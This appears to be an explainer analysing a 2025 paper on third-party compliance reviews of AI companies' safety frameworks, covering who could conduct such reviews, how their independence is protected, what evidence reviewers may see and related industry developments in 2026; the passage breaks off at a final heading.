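# Design options in the 2025 paper on third-party compliance reviews by John Lidiard and co-authors: reviewers, access and scope

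## The paper and what a compliance review checks

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* is a research paper from May 2025, revised that July, about how an independent outsider could check whether an AI company follows its own safety rules. Aidan Homewood led the work with 13 co-authors, and John Lidiard is listed third among them. Frontier models are the most capable AI models of the day, and a safety framework is the policy a company publishes for keeping severe risks from those models at an acceptable level.

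In a typical framework, a company names the dangers it worries about, describes how staff will test for them, and sets capability thresholds beyond which a model must have particular safeguards. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy followed this pattern. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company defined levels of capability, matched them to required safeguards, and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It also made procedural promises, such as appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements include plans for internal and external oversight of how well a company carries out its policy.

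AI safety frameworks are recent. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung's *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies that had one and 13 more that had promised one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) put the number of companies with one at 12 by November 2025, and added that implementation can be mixed.

Outsiders have a hard time telling how mixed a company's compliance is, because the evidence consists of things like test results, security logs, meeting notes, and emails approving a launch. Homewood and co-authors list 24 kinds of evidence that a reviewer might use and rate only two as public: the company's own publications, and access to the model through a programming interface. People inside the company may also see only part of the evidence. A board mostly hears what executives report to it, and an engineer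 may know how one team tests for cyber risk but not whether the security team did its part.

A dispute from February 2026 shows the difficulty. When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, it wrote that this was its first launch treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity, a precaution it took because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks companies' safety policies, argued in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the rating should have triggered further safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and thought OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). Readers cannot settle the dispute from the two statements, because it is partly about what a sentence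 means and partly about what OpenAI's staff did, which only internal records would show.

### Compliance and adequacy

In a compliance review, an independent outside party checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. This is a narrower question than whether the company is safe. Suppose a company promises to run one test for dangerous hacking abilities before each release and to have a senior manager consider the result. If the result is alarming and the manager considers it for an afternoon but releases the model anyway, the company has still complied with its framework.

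An adequacy review would catch this, because the reviewer judges whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, is good enough to contain the risks. Many critics think real frameworks would fail one. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, concludes in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) that the leading labs' public frameworks contain no adequate strategy for catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' documents against 65 criteria. Such scoring covers only part of adequacy, because a published text doesn't show how staff apply it. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* credited five companies with fuller frameworks but found that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and "genuinely independent audits".

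One reason to check compliance with such weak frameworks is that improving the text helps only if the company follows it. Critics who win a stricter clause also need to know whether it changed what the company does. Reviewers therefore need to assess both the framework and compliance with it, and later work combines the two. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to verify companies' claims and to judge their systems and practices against the company's stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. A compliance review uses only the first of these three standards. Homewood co-wrote that paper too, but Lidiard did not.

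The 2025 paper cites a study of adequacy reviews as "Lidiard et al., forthcoming". No published version has turned up. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the organisation's publications for the year, including the compliance paper but no adequacy study by Lidiard. Lidiard's staff page lists no publications, which is weak evidence that the study is unpublished, since the page omits the compliance paper too.

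The word "review" fits the paper's narrow aim better than "audit". An audit usually measures a firm against rules that others have set, such as accounting standards, and the law often requires one. A safety framework is the company's own document, and there is no settled method for testing whether the company has kept to it. Homewood and co-authors also consider only voluntary reviews, which the company itself commissions. They use "compliance audits" for checks against legal requirements and for checks that governments might one day mandate, a subject they leave to future research.

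Since the paper was written, California has begun requiring AI companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more to publish a safety framework covering catastrophic risks, Fortune (2026) reported in August. The same law bars misleading statements about compliance. It is now riskier for a company to ignore its own framework, which is a reason to commission a review and catch any violations early. The added risk is also a reason to hesitate, because a review could create legal exposure, as Homewood and co-authors had already warned, if it reveals that the company knew of potential harms and did not respond properly.

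### Authors and method

Homewood is the lead and corresponding author. Both Homewood and Lidiard are research scholars at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation headquartered in London. GovAI lists Homewood's interests as safety frameworks and external assurance. According to GovAI, Lidiard works on UK AI policy and was previously a senior policy adviser on digital technology in the UK government. Lidiard also helped deliver misuse evaluations at the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. Because the paper has 14 authors, its positions should not be attributed to Lidiard individually.

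For each design question, Lidiard and co-authors set out plausible options and weigh their advantages and drawbacks. They draw on academic research on auditing and on practice in other fields, including financial audits, security certification and the nuclear industry's confidential peer reviews. They also received comments from participants in a workshop on auditing safety frameworks. They did not test a review at any company.

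Evidence from other industries is more useful for some questions than for others. There are decades of experience with who should sign a report and what happens when a client pays its own examiner, but much less that helps determine whether an outsider can confirm that a company tested a model's abilities properly. Lidiard and co-authors acknowledge something close to this when they ask for more experimentation on which organisations, or combinations of them, should do the reviewing.

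### Six questions, three levels of effort

The authors divide the design of a review into six questions:

1. Who conducts it? The candidates are the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte), evaluation firms that test frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research, consulting firms, AI audit firms, security audit firms, law firms, or some combination.
2. What information sources may the reviewer draw on? The authors sort these into structural (organisation charts, board minutes), procedural (process documents, internal reports), operational (staff interviews, watching people work) and technical (test results, system logs, the model itself).
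3. How does the reviewer assess compliance? The reviewer can grade the commitments as written or rate the maturity of the company's processes on a scale. The third option is a control framework: a list of objectives drawn from the safety framework, each with specific policies, processes or technical measures that the reviewer can mark as implemented or not.
4. What does the company disclose to outsiders?
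5. Does a finding of noncompliance hold up development or deployment?
6. When do reviews take place: ad hoc, at fixed intervals, or after events such as a model release or a major incident?

For each question they then suggest three approaches.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm plus an evaluation firm | Big Four firm plus domain experts |
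| Information sources | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | Structural, procedural, operational and technical |
| Assessment | Use the safety framework as written | Use a light-touch control framework | Use a comprehensive control framework |
| External disclosure | Acknowledge publicly that the review happened | Publish the overall result; give key stakeholders a summary report privately | Publish the summary report; give key stakeholders detailed results privately |
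| Response to noncompliance | Delay nothing | Hold back some actions until the company complies in a few key areas | Hold back some actions until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A company can combine options from different columns, within limits. An evaluation firm adds little if it sees only organisation charts and board minutes, which are usually too general for testing controls. Lidiard and his co-authors think the first two approaches are feasible for a leading company commissioning its first review.

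Together, the options in the minimalist column seem weak. An accounting firm, which Lidiard and co-authors rate low on AI expertise, reads high-level documents and assesses compliance with commitments that may be loosely worded. The public then learns that a review took place. This might be useful practice for the company, but it would give outsiders almost no reason to feel more confident. The "comprehensive" options are not always the strictest, as those for disclosure and delay show.

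The authors consider four options for disclosure: saying nothing, stating that a review took place, publishing a summary, or publishing a detailed report with planned follow-up actions. Technology companies often take the second option with security certificates, advertising the certificate but keeping the audit report confidential. Publishing more gives outsiders more assurance and the company a stronger motive to fix problems, but it puts the company's secrets and reputation at some risk. Readers may suspect that a summary is cherry-picked, so the authors suggest that the reviewer could write it. None of the three approaches includes a detailed public report, even with redactions, though the authors list it as an option.

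If the reviewer finds gaps, the company can proceed anyway, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. These actions might include training a model, deploying it internally or releasing it to the public. Waiting for full compliance creates the strongest incentive to fix gaps but costs the most, and even the comprehensive approach doesn't go that far. Under the middle option, the company chooses the key areas in advance and may then act only on the findings it agrees with. This is a weakness, because a company in a hurry to launch could disagree with inconvenient findings.

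### Claimed benefits and challenges

Homewood and co-authors claim that compliance reviews improve compliance and provide assurance to people both inside and outside the company. Assurance here means the justified confidence that a review gives people who cannot check for themselves. The case for better compliance is fairly direct, since a reviewer can point out gaps that staff then close. Directors and employees gain a view of the company that does not depend on management's account. The benefit to customers, governments and the public depends almost entirely on disclosure, because they gain no assurance from a review that the company keeps secret.

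An internal but independent team could provide some of this, and may understand the company better. Lidiard and co-authors doubt that it could match an outside reviewer's independence or experience of risk management. They see internal reviews as a complement to external ones, and suggest running an internal review first so that the company can fix problems before the external review.

Lidiard and his co-authors weigh the benefits of compliance reviews against information security risks, cost, damage to reputation, the vagueness of many commitments, and the chance that employees will censor themselves in front of a reviewer. They also worry that a reviewer may declare a compliant company noncompliant, which brings it unjustified bad publicity. Passing a noncompliant company, which they call a false positive, is worse for everyone else because people who were rightly unsure become wrongly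 confident. To guard against wrong verdicts, they propose adequate information, enough expertise and resources, and a reviewer who sells the company no other services. They believe that established audit practice can partly mitigate all these problems. That is reasonable but untested for AI safety frameworks, and a company that takes the minimalist approach gives up much of the information, expertise and resources that a reviewer needs to avoid wrong verdicts.

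## Who could conduct the review, and how independence is protected

A reviewer can pass a noncompliant company because it misunderstands the evidence or because it wants to keep the client. Homewood and colleagues discuss the risk of misunderstanding at length, rating six types of firm on their expertise, reputation and handling of confidential information. They discuss the incentive to keep clients only briefly, mostly when covering false results.

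### Six types of reviewer

| Criterion | Big Four firms | Evaluation firms | Consulting firms | AI audit firms | Security audit firms | Law firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI expertise | Low | High | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Risk management expertise | High | Medium | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Compliance review expertise | High | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Public reputation | High | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
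| Ability to handle sensitive information | High | Medium | High | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the authors' judgements, which they explain and partly support with research on auditing. The authors let each company decide how much weight to give each criterion.

The Big Four accounting firms are the strongest candidates. In 2017 they audited the accounts of every company in the S&P 500. They also check compliance with laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act, and they work for banks and defence clients, which guard their information closely. Their weakness is frontier AI. All four have responsible AI teams, but these teams don't usually work on frontier models. The quality of a Big Four audit may also depend on experienced partners, who may not exist yet in this field. The firms may not want the work, because the market is small compared with their existing business and could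 put their reputation at risk.

Evaluation firms have nearly the opposite strengths. They know how to test frontier models, and their existing relationships with AI companies suggest that they have already dealt with the companies' security concerns. But they are small, and none had conducted a compliance review when the paper appeared. In 2026 METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, but it was judging a claim about risk rather than compliance.

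AI audit firms, such as BABL AI and Holistic AI, check AI products against standards and laws, including New York City's rules on bias audits. Some are good at turning abstract policies into steps that staff can follow, which would help with vaguely worded frameworks. They get a Low rating for handling sensitive information because their usual clients use AI models rather than build them, and have less to protect than a bank or a defence contractor.

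Security audit firms, such as NCC Group and Mandiant, probe computer systems for weaknesses and are used to handling confidential material. They know less about the dangers specific to frontier AI and about governance questions, such as whether the right executive approved a launch. Mandiant also belongs to Google, which has its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues note the ownership but don't discuss the conflict of interest it creates. Few people would trust Mandiant's verdict on Google DeepMind, and OpenAI might not want a Google subsidiary reading its security logs.

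The case for consulting firms such as McKinsey and Accenture is the weakest. They understand risk management and have served governments and banks, but most do not offer structured compliance reviews, and Lidiard and co-authors find that they have no advantage over the Big Four.

Law firms conduct internal investigations and sometimes act as outside monitors, so they are skilled at gathering evidence through interviews. In many jurisdictions, attorney-client privilege can also protect what they find, which would appeal to a company that fears a review could create legal exposure. But privilege might also leave outsiders with less assurance, because a company that shares privileged findings may lose the protection. Lidiard and co-authors doubt that even law firms specialising in AI governance know enough about frontier systems, and note that these firms rarely handle sensitive details about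 computer security.

The table favours the Big Four if its ratings are treated as scores. Consulting, security audit and law firms never score higher than the Big Four on any criterion, and evaluation firms and AI audit firms do so only on AI expertise. But this result depends on the choice of criteria. The table has no row for cost, spare capacity or legal privilege, and a security audit firm's knowledge of computer systems adds little to its ratings outside risk management and the handling of secrets.

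Homewood and colleagues don't propose a government body as the reviewer, even though Britain's AI Security Institute already tests advanced models. This may be because they focus on voluntary reviews, although a company could volunteer for a government review too. Governments have other roles in the paper. A company could share its results confidentially with officials, who could then vouch for the reviews to people who had seen less detail, roughly as happens in bank supervision. Governments might also make such reviews compulsory one day.

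### Combining firms

Since no type of firm scores High on everything, the authors consider reviews by two or more firms together. A company could set this up in three ways:

- It signs a separate contract with each firm.
- It hires a consortium, in which the firms act as a single provider.
- It hires one lead firm, which brings in others as subcontractors.

Using several firms costs more to set up than hiring one. With separate contracts or a consortium, employees may be unsure which firm is responsible for what. If several firms share responsibility for the outcome, it may be harder to decide who should act when the review finds a problem. The authors lean towards a Big Four firm as the lead, because these firms routinely hire specialists as subcontractors and may already have suitable partners. The paper's two higher levels of effort both use this structure.

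Lidiard and co-authors favour pairing a Big Four firm with an evaluation firm, and their ratings help explain why. If we take the better of the two firms' ratings on each criterion, this pair scores High on all five. The evaluation firm is rated High for AI expertise, the Big Four firm for risk management, compliance reviews and handling sensitive information, and both for reputation. No other pair scores High on all five, because only evaluation firms are rated High for AI expertise and only Big Four firms for compliance reviews. An evaluation firm paired with a security audit firm scores High on four criteria but Medium on compliance reviews. The authors similarly say that this pair could have enough expertise but might lack experience of compliance reviews.

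Taking the better of the two firms' ratings makes sense for expertise, because each firm fills a gap in the other's knowledge. Suppose a framework requires a test for dangerous hacking abilities before each release. Accountants can confirm that the test took place before the launch and that the named manager approved the result. They probably can't tell whether staff tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, but an evaluation firm can. The combination works provided that the firms talk to each other and the lead firm doesn't weaken the specialist's findings.

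The same method is doubtful for secrets, although Homewood and colleagues expect the pair to remain highly able to handle them. If both firms hold a copy of the company's test results, a thief can target whichever firm protects them less well. Taking the worse rating on this criterion would be more cautious, and would put the Big Four firm and the evaluation firm at Medium. Adding an AI audit firm would lower the team's rating to Low. Homewood and colleagues do not make this calculation, and it is too pessimistic if each firm sees only what it needs. A company could let the evaluation firm examine test results in a secure room on the company's premises and take nothing away. But this gives limited protection, because the company hires the evaluation firm specifically to examine technical evidence, most of which Homewood and colleagues class as highly confidential. Their comprehensive approach,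 with several specialist subcontractors, adds expertise but also creates more places from which information could leak.

The choice of structure also affects how unfavorable findings reach the company's board. Under separate contracts, an evaluation firm can report a failed test directly to the board, but the company can decline to renew that one contract. A subcontractor is paid by the lead firm, which gives it some distance from the AI company, but its findings reach the board through a lead firm that may want to keep the client. Lidiard and co-authors discuss the three structures in terms of cost, clarity and accountability, but don't consider which would best protect an unwelcome finding.

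### Who chooses and pays

Independence is not one of the five criteria, so a firm could score High on all of them and still have good reason to go easy on the company. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that auditors want to keep large clients, which can make their reports too favourable, particularly in a market with few competitors. This pressure may be stronger for smaller auditors, since one large client can supply much of their income. A reviewer that also sells the company consulting or model evaluations has a further conflict of interest. However, Homewood and colleagues also note that companies tend to look for highly reputable auditors, which gives auditors a reason to protect their reputations.

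A reviewer's concern for its reputation protects the public only if people eventually find out about bad reviews. In finance, an auditor's reputation suffers when a company collapses shortly after a clean audit. If a reviewer wrongly passes an AI company, the mistake may never come to light, because a company can skip a required test without any harm following. And if the company has announced only that a review took place, outsiders may not know what the reviewer concluded or even who it was.

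The main remedy that Lidiard and co-authors propose for conflicts of interest is a reviewer that sells the company nothing else. This is hard to reconcile with their recommendation to add an evaluation firm to the team, because they count these firms' existing relationships with AI companies as an advantage. An evaluation firm that the company already pays to test its models has the conflict they warn about, and it might also have to judge whether its own tests met the framework's requirements. To follow the remedy, a company would have to find an evaluation firm that it doesn't otherwise pay, and there are few to choose from.

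Control frameworks raise a similar problem. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a professional services firm could help the company identify or design its controls before the review. If the same firm then conducted the review, it would be assessing its own work. Their advice against buying other services from the reviewer would rule this out, but they don't say so, and a company might find it convenient to hire one firm for both jobs.

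Even a reviewer with no other business at the company has one obvious conflict of interest, because the company chooses the reviewer, agrees the scope, pays the fee and decides whether there will be another review. The safeguards proposed by Lidiard and his co-authors all rely on the company to apply them. They don't consider letting someone else appoint the reviewer or paying the reviewer from a common fund, which would deal with this conflict most directly.

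An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence of how much such arrangements can matter. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes the two-year study, which was run with the state's environmental regulator. Gujarat already required certain polluting plants to submit yearly audits by private firms, which the plants chose and paid themselves. About half of the 473 plants in the experiment stayed under this system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. They also had engineers repeat a sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors partly according to their accuracy.

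The old system hid most violations. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system.

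These results don't transfer directly to AI companies. In Gujarat, a regulator required the audits and could act on them, whereas Homewood and colleagues consider a company that volunteers for review, perhaps because it wants to know how it is doing. A Big Four firm probably also has more to lose from a scandal than a local environmental auditor. And because the researchers changed several things together, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from no longer having plants choose and pay their auditors, and how much came from the repeat measurements.

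AI companies may be harder to review in one respect. A second engineer can repeat a particulate reading, but many commitments in safety frameworks are open to interpretation, so a reviewer who wants to please the company can settle each doubtful point in its favour without reporting anything false. Repeat checks would catch less of this bias. It would still be worth having a second firm redo a sample of the reviewer's work, as the Gujarat engineers did, at least for commitments that are specific enough to check. Lidiard and his co-authors suggest using several reviewers to widen expertise, but do not suggest having one check another's work.

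### Anthropic's trust and the White House accord

An April 2026 update to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the company's selection of external reviewers, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2023). Management therefore no longer makes this choice alone, though the change may not cover compliance reviews. The trust is a governing body that elects a majority of Anthropic's board. It may also request external reviews of the company's Risk Reports, in which Anthropic estimates the risks from its deployed models. The policy sets conflict-of-interest rules for those reviewers too.

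Approval by the trust is a weaker protection than Gujarat's random assignment because Anthropic still proposes the names, but management can no longer pick the most agreeable reviewer without the trust's consent. It is less clear whether the trust has a say in who reviews compliance. Anthropic had already committed to commissioning compliance reviews when Homewood and colleagues wrote, but it mentions only Risk Reports in describing the April update, and a review of those is closer to an adequacy review. Requiring the trust's approval for the compliance reviewer as well would be a small change.

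A wider commitment came in September 2026, when Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The two-page agreement is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that, under the accord, companies should have internal controls for risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and an internal team to check them. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes any problems.

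The external auditor's task overlaps with a compliance review but differs from it, because a company's controls might all work as intended while the company breaks a promise in its safety framework that none of them covers. The board committee is useful because it lets the auditor report bad news to someone other than the executives responsible for it. The committee would protect independence better if it also hired the auditor, but Mascellino reports no such requirement.

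In early December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a meeting of the board committee by the end of January. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. A new auditor would need time to arrange access and security, so the short notice also favours firms that already have a relationship with the company, and these are the most likely to have conflicts of interest.

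In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai objects that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to make them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could then meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps to design a company's safety controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report on them. The proposed remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work begins, and independent checks on the quality of assessors' work.

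Desai has a commercial interest in this argument because Schellman sells accredited AI assurance. Rules requiring accreditation or formal qualifications would probably bring it business and might exclude smaller evaluation firms that know more about frontier models. The case for disclosing conflicts is equally strong whoever makes it, and disclosure would be only a small burden on the six companies. But under the proposals, each company would still choose and pay its own assessor, as Schellman's clients do now.

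## What the reviewer is allowed to see

A capable and independent reviewer can still reach the wrong verdict if the company shows it too little. The four tiers of information sources that Homewood and colleagues set out run from how a company intends to govern itself (structural), through how it puts those intentions into practice (procedural) and how people actually do the work (operational), to the models and the systems around them (technical). The authors also rate how confidential each source is:

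| Tier | Public | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Public outputs | Organisation charts; signed statements by management | Board minutes; interviews with executives; earlier internal reviews | – |
| Procedural | – | Process documents; internal reports | System documentation; approval emails and request tickets; interviews with process owners | – |
| Operational | – | Inquiries to outside parties | Staff interviews; casual conversations; attending meetings | Operational messages; walkthroughs |
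| Technical | Model access through a programming interface | – | – | Evaluation results; monitoring tools; system logs; the reviewer's own tests; model architecture and development process; privacy-preserving access to model weights |

Structural sources take little effort to provide, because they are mostly electronic documents and a few senior people can handle the requests. They show a reviewer who is formally responsible for a decision and what the board heard about it, but not whether practice has drifted from policy. A signed statement that the company ran every required test also belongs in this tier, and it leaves the reviewer relying on the word of the people under review.

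Procedural sources let a reviewer confirm that a process exists and follow one event through it, such as a launch approval, but they do not show unwritten habits. Staff who know that a reviewer will read their tickets may also move sensitive discussions elsewhere, which would make the written record less useful the more reviewers rely on it.

Operational sources include walkthroughs, in which the reviewer watches a workflow from start to finish and notes who does each step. This can expose a check that everyone skips. Walkthroughs take a lot of staff time, and people may be more careful than usual while someone is watching.

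Technical sources let the reviewer test a claim against data. If a framework requires a test for hacking abilities before each release, logs and results can show when the test ran and on which version of the model, but not why a manager found the result acceptable. Many technical checks need expertise and computing power that an accounting firm lacks. Homewood and colleagues think safe access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, needs better privacy-preserving technology.

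Interviews appear in three of the tiers, so a company that promises "interviews" without saying with whom has committed to very little. Executives can explain what the company intends, the people who run a process can explain how it should work, and ordinary staff can describe what happened before the last launch. All three kinds of interview are rated Medium for confidentiality, so confidentiality is no reason to let a reviewer interview executives but not engineers.

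The paper is less clear about logs. Its text includes logs among procedural sources, but its table lists system logs as technical and rates them High. A company that agreed to provide "procedural sources" could reasonably refuse to hand over its logs, and the reviewer could just as reasonably expect them. Naming each source in the contract would be safer.

### Following one commitment through the tiers

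Homewood and colleagues give the example of a framework that commits a company to "solicit internal and external feedback on the capabilities report", a document about what a model can do. They use the example to discuss grading and don't apply it to the four tiers, but it is a good test of the tiers.

The published framework contains the company's promise and an organisation chart may name the person responsible for keeping it, but both show only what the company intends to do. Board minutes might record an executive telling directors that the company had consulted outside experts, but this is still the company's own account.

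Procedural sources are better evidence of whether the company complied. A process document may specify whom to ask and by when, and emails can show that someone sent the report to four outside experts on a Monday. If the launch approval is dated that Tuesday, the reviewer can spot a possible problem without knowing anything about AI. But an email can't show whether the experts received the full report or had time to read it.

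The reviewer can check whether the external consultation took place by asking the people said to have been consulted. The paper calls this an external inquiry, places it in the operational tier and rates its confidentiality Low. It is probably the best evidence available on this point, and it takes a few phone calls. However, the paper's "more ambitious" approach gives staff interviews as its only example of an operational source, so a company that follows it closely might leave external inquiries out. Staff interviews can help check the internal half of the promise by showing whether colleagues had a real chance to criticise the report.

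Technical sources add little on whether the company asked for feedback. They could, however, show that the report sent to the experts left out the most worrying test results, which would make it doubtful that the company sought feedback on the real report.

It would therefore make sense to choose sources for each commitment instead of granting or denying access to whole tiers. A reviewer could question outside experts about the feedback and inspect logs to check a testing requirement, without access to the model weights.

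### How access limits other choices

If a company restricts access, fewer kinds of reviewer are worth hiring. Homewood and colleagues point out that when the reviewer sees only structural sources, an evaluation firm adds little and a control framework may be inappropriate. For example, one control might be a meeting after each release to check that the company's safety argument still holds. Board minutes are unlikely to mention such a meeting, so the reviewer could not mark the control as implemented or missing.

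Even under the paper's comprehensive approach, companies may exempt sources they consider particularly sensitive or costly to provide. The exemption is sensible for model weights, which few commitments require a reviewer to inspect. But a company could also use it to withhold the records most likely to reveal a violation. The paper does suggest acknowledging where information may be insufficient, and notes that a reviewer might report being unable to determine compliance with a requirement.

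Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They say established auditing standards already allow this, and they want a fair process for settling disputes. Drawing an adverse inference would remove much of the benefit of hiding bad evidence. But in a voluntary review, the company has to agree to the rule beforehand, and the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to agree.

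### The security objection

A reviewer may learn who supplies a company's hardware and software, how its security systems work and where they are weak, all of which would help an attacker. The most serious loss would be the model weights, because a thief could run the model without the company's safeguards. Unwritten knowledge about how to train a model is also valuable.

As evidence that outsiders can cause breaches, Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020, or about 12 a year. The figure covers third parties in general. We can't work out how risky a compliance review is without knowing how many outsiders had access to these firms and how many of them were reviewers.

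They also describe a breach at the bank Capital One. In their account, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a cloud security compliance review and later exploited it to reach the bank's data. They cite no specific source for this, so the claim that a review exposed the flaw deserves some caution. Even without the example, it is reasonable to worry that anyone who learns of a weakness could misuse it.

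The paper borrows its safeguards from other sensitive industries:

- An audit trail records which files each reviewer opens.
- The reviewers divide up their duties, and each person can open only the files needed for their own part.
- Reviewers read the most sensitive documents in a dedicated room, where staff escort them and check materials in and out.
- The company vets reviewers much as it vets new employees.

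These measures work better together. Dividing duties limits what one dishonest person can take, while an audit trail mostly helps identify that person afterwards. But the company can also use an audit trail to see what the reviewer is investigating. Brundage and colleagues want secure testing environments to prevent the company from watching or influencing an auditor's tests, partly so that it can't prepare for them. A company could meet both aims by giving the trail only to a small security team that isn't allowed to share it with the staff under review, although neither paper proposes this.

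Recent practice suggests that companies can manage deep access if they want to. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, describes the terms. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. METR keeps them separate from its other staff. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. It withholds the architectural details because it considers them dangerous to leak and usually unimportant for assessing risk, though staff can share them with explicit internal approval.

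This team assesses risk, not compliance, but a compliance review would need many of the same records. A company that gives outsiders this much access would struggle to argue that, for security reasons, a compliance reviewer can see only organisation charts and board minutes. Smaller companies have a better excuse for limiting access, because the hardware, vetting and supervision cost money.

### Why employees may hold back

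An engineer who tells a reviewer about a skipped test may get a colleague or manager in trouble or put a launch at risk. Homewood and colleagues suggest that employees might keep quiet because they fear retaliation or doubt that speaking up will change anything. Employees may also want to protect their pay, particularly if a successful launch would raise the value of the whole company. The paper cites research in which groups behaved dishonestly when their members shared the rewards. Some employees may worry that talking to an outsider breaches a confidentiality agreement.

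The paper's remedies include anonymous surveys, private interviews, protection for whistleblowers and clear explanations of what confidentiality agreements cover. Anonymity is difficult in a small team. If three people run a company's biological tests, a detailed complaint about those tests will probably reveal who wrote it. A reviewer can reduce this risk by interviewing everyone on the team, using the complaint only as a lead, and basing the published finding on a log or an email.

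Lidiard and co-authors also suggest bonuses for compliance and penalties for noncompliance. These might make staff follow the framework more closely, but they also give anyone who has broken it a financial reason to hide the fact. It would be better to reward people for reporting problems, or at least to exempt problems they report themselves.

In the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff a way to report possible noncompliance anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, along with protection from retaliation. The officer works inside the company, so this process helps an outside reviewer only if the reviewer may read the reports and see what happened to them. Anthropic has since given staff a broader instruction, which, according to 春夏冬, encourages them to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk,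 the risk that models act against their developers' intentions. This is close to the paper's advice that management should tell employees explicitly what to share. It should help employees who are unsure what they may say, though probably not those who fear losing a bonus or a friendship.

### Access and levels of assurance

Lidiard and co-authors say that broader access supports more confident findings, but they don't say how confident. Brundage and colleagues try to answer this with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which relate an auditor's access to the mistakes and deceptions the auditor could still miss.

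| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through a programming interface; limited documents, mostly about one system | Gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2: moderate | At least several months | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
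| AAL-3: high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; short-notice inspections; several independent audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The authors estimated, though they were very uncertain, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 the highest level achieved in existing practice. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought that if significant investment began soon, AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

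For a compliance review, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. An AAL-1 auditor can notice a glaring mismatch between a company's policy and its documents, but takes most of what the company says on trust. An AAL-2 auditor can find gaps between policy and practice in the areas it examines. In one sample conclusion for this level, the auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it "followed" the release gate, the set of checks that a model must pass before launch. A review based on organisation charts and board minutes could not support this compliance finding.

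The "more ambitious" approach in the 2025 paper falls between these levels. Its process documents and staff interviews resemble the organisational evidence in AAL-2, but it leaves out the test results and logs that a reviewer would need to reproduce evaluations. The comprehensive approach comes closer to AAL-2. Neither is designed to catch a company determined to deceive its reviewer, which would require something nearer to AAL-3. This is probably acceptable for a company that wants to know whether its own staff follow the rules, but it is a more serious limitation for one that wants to persuade a sceptical government with the result.

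### What withheld evidence changed at Anthropic

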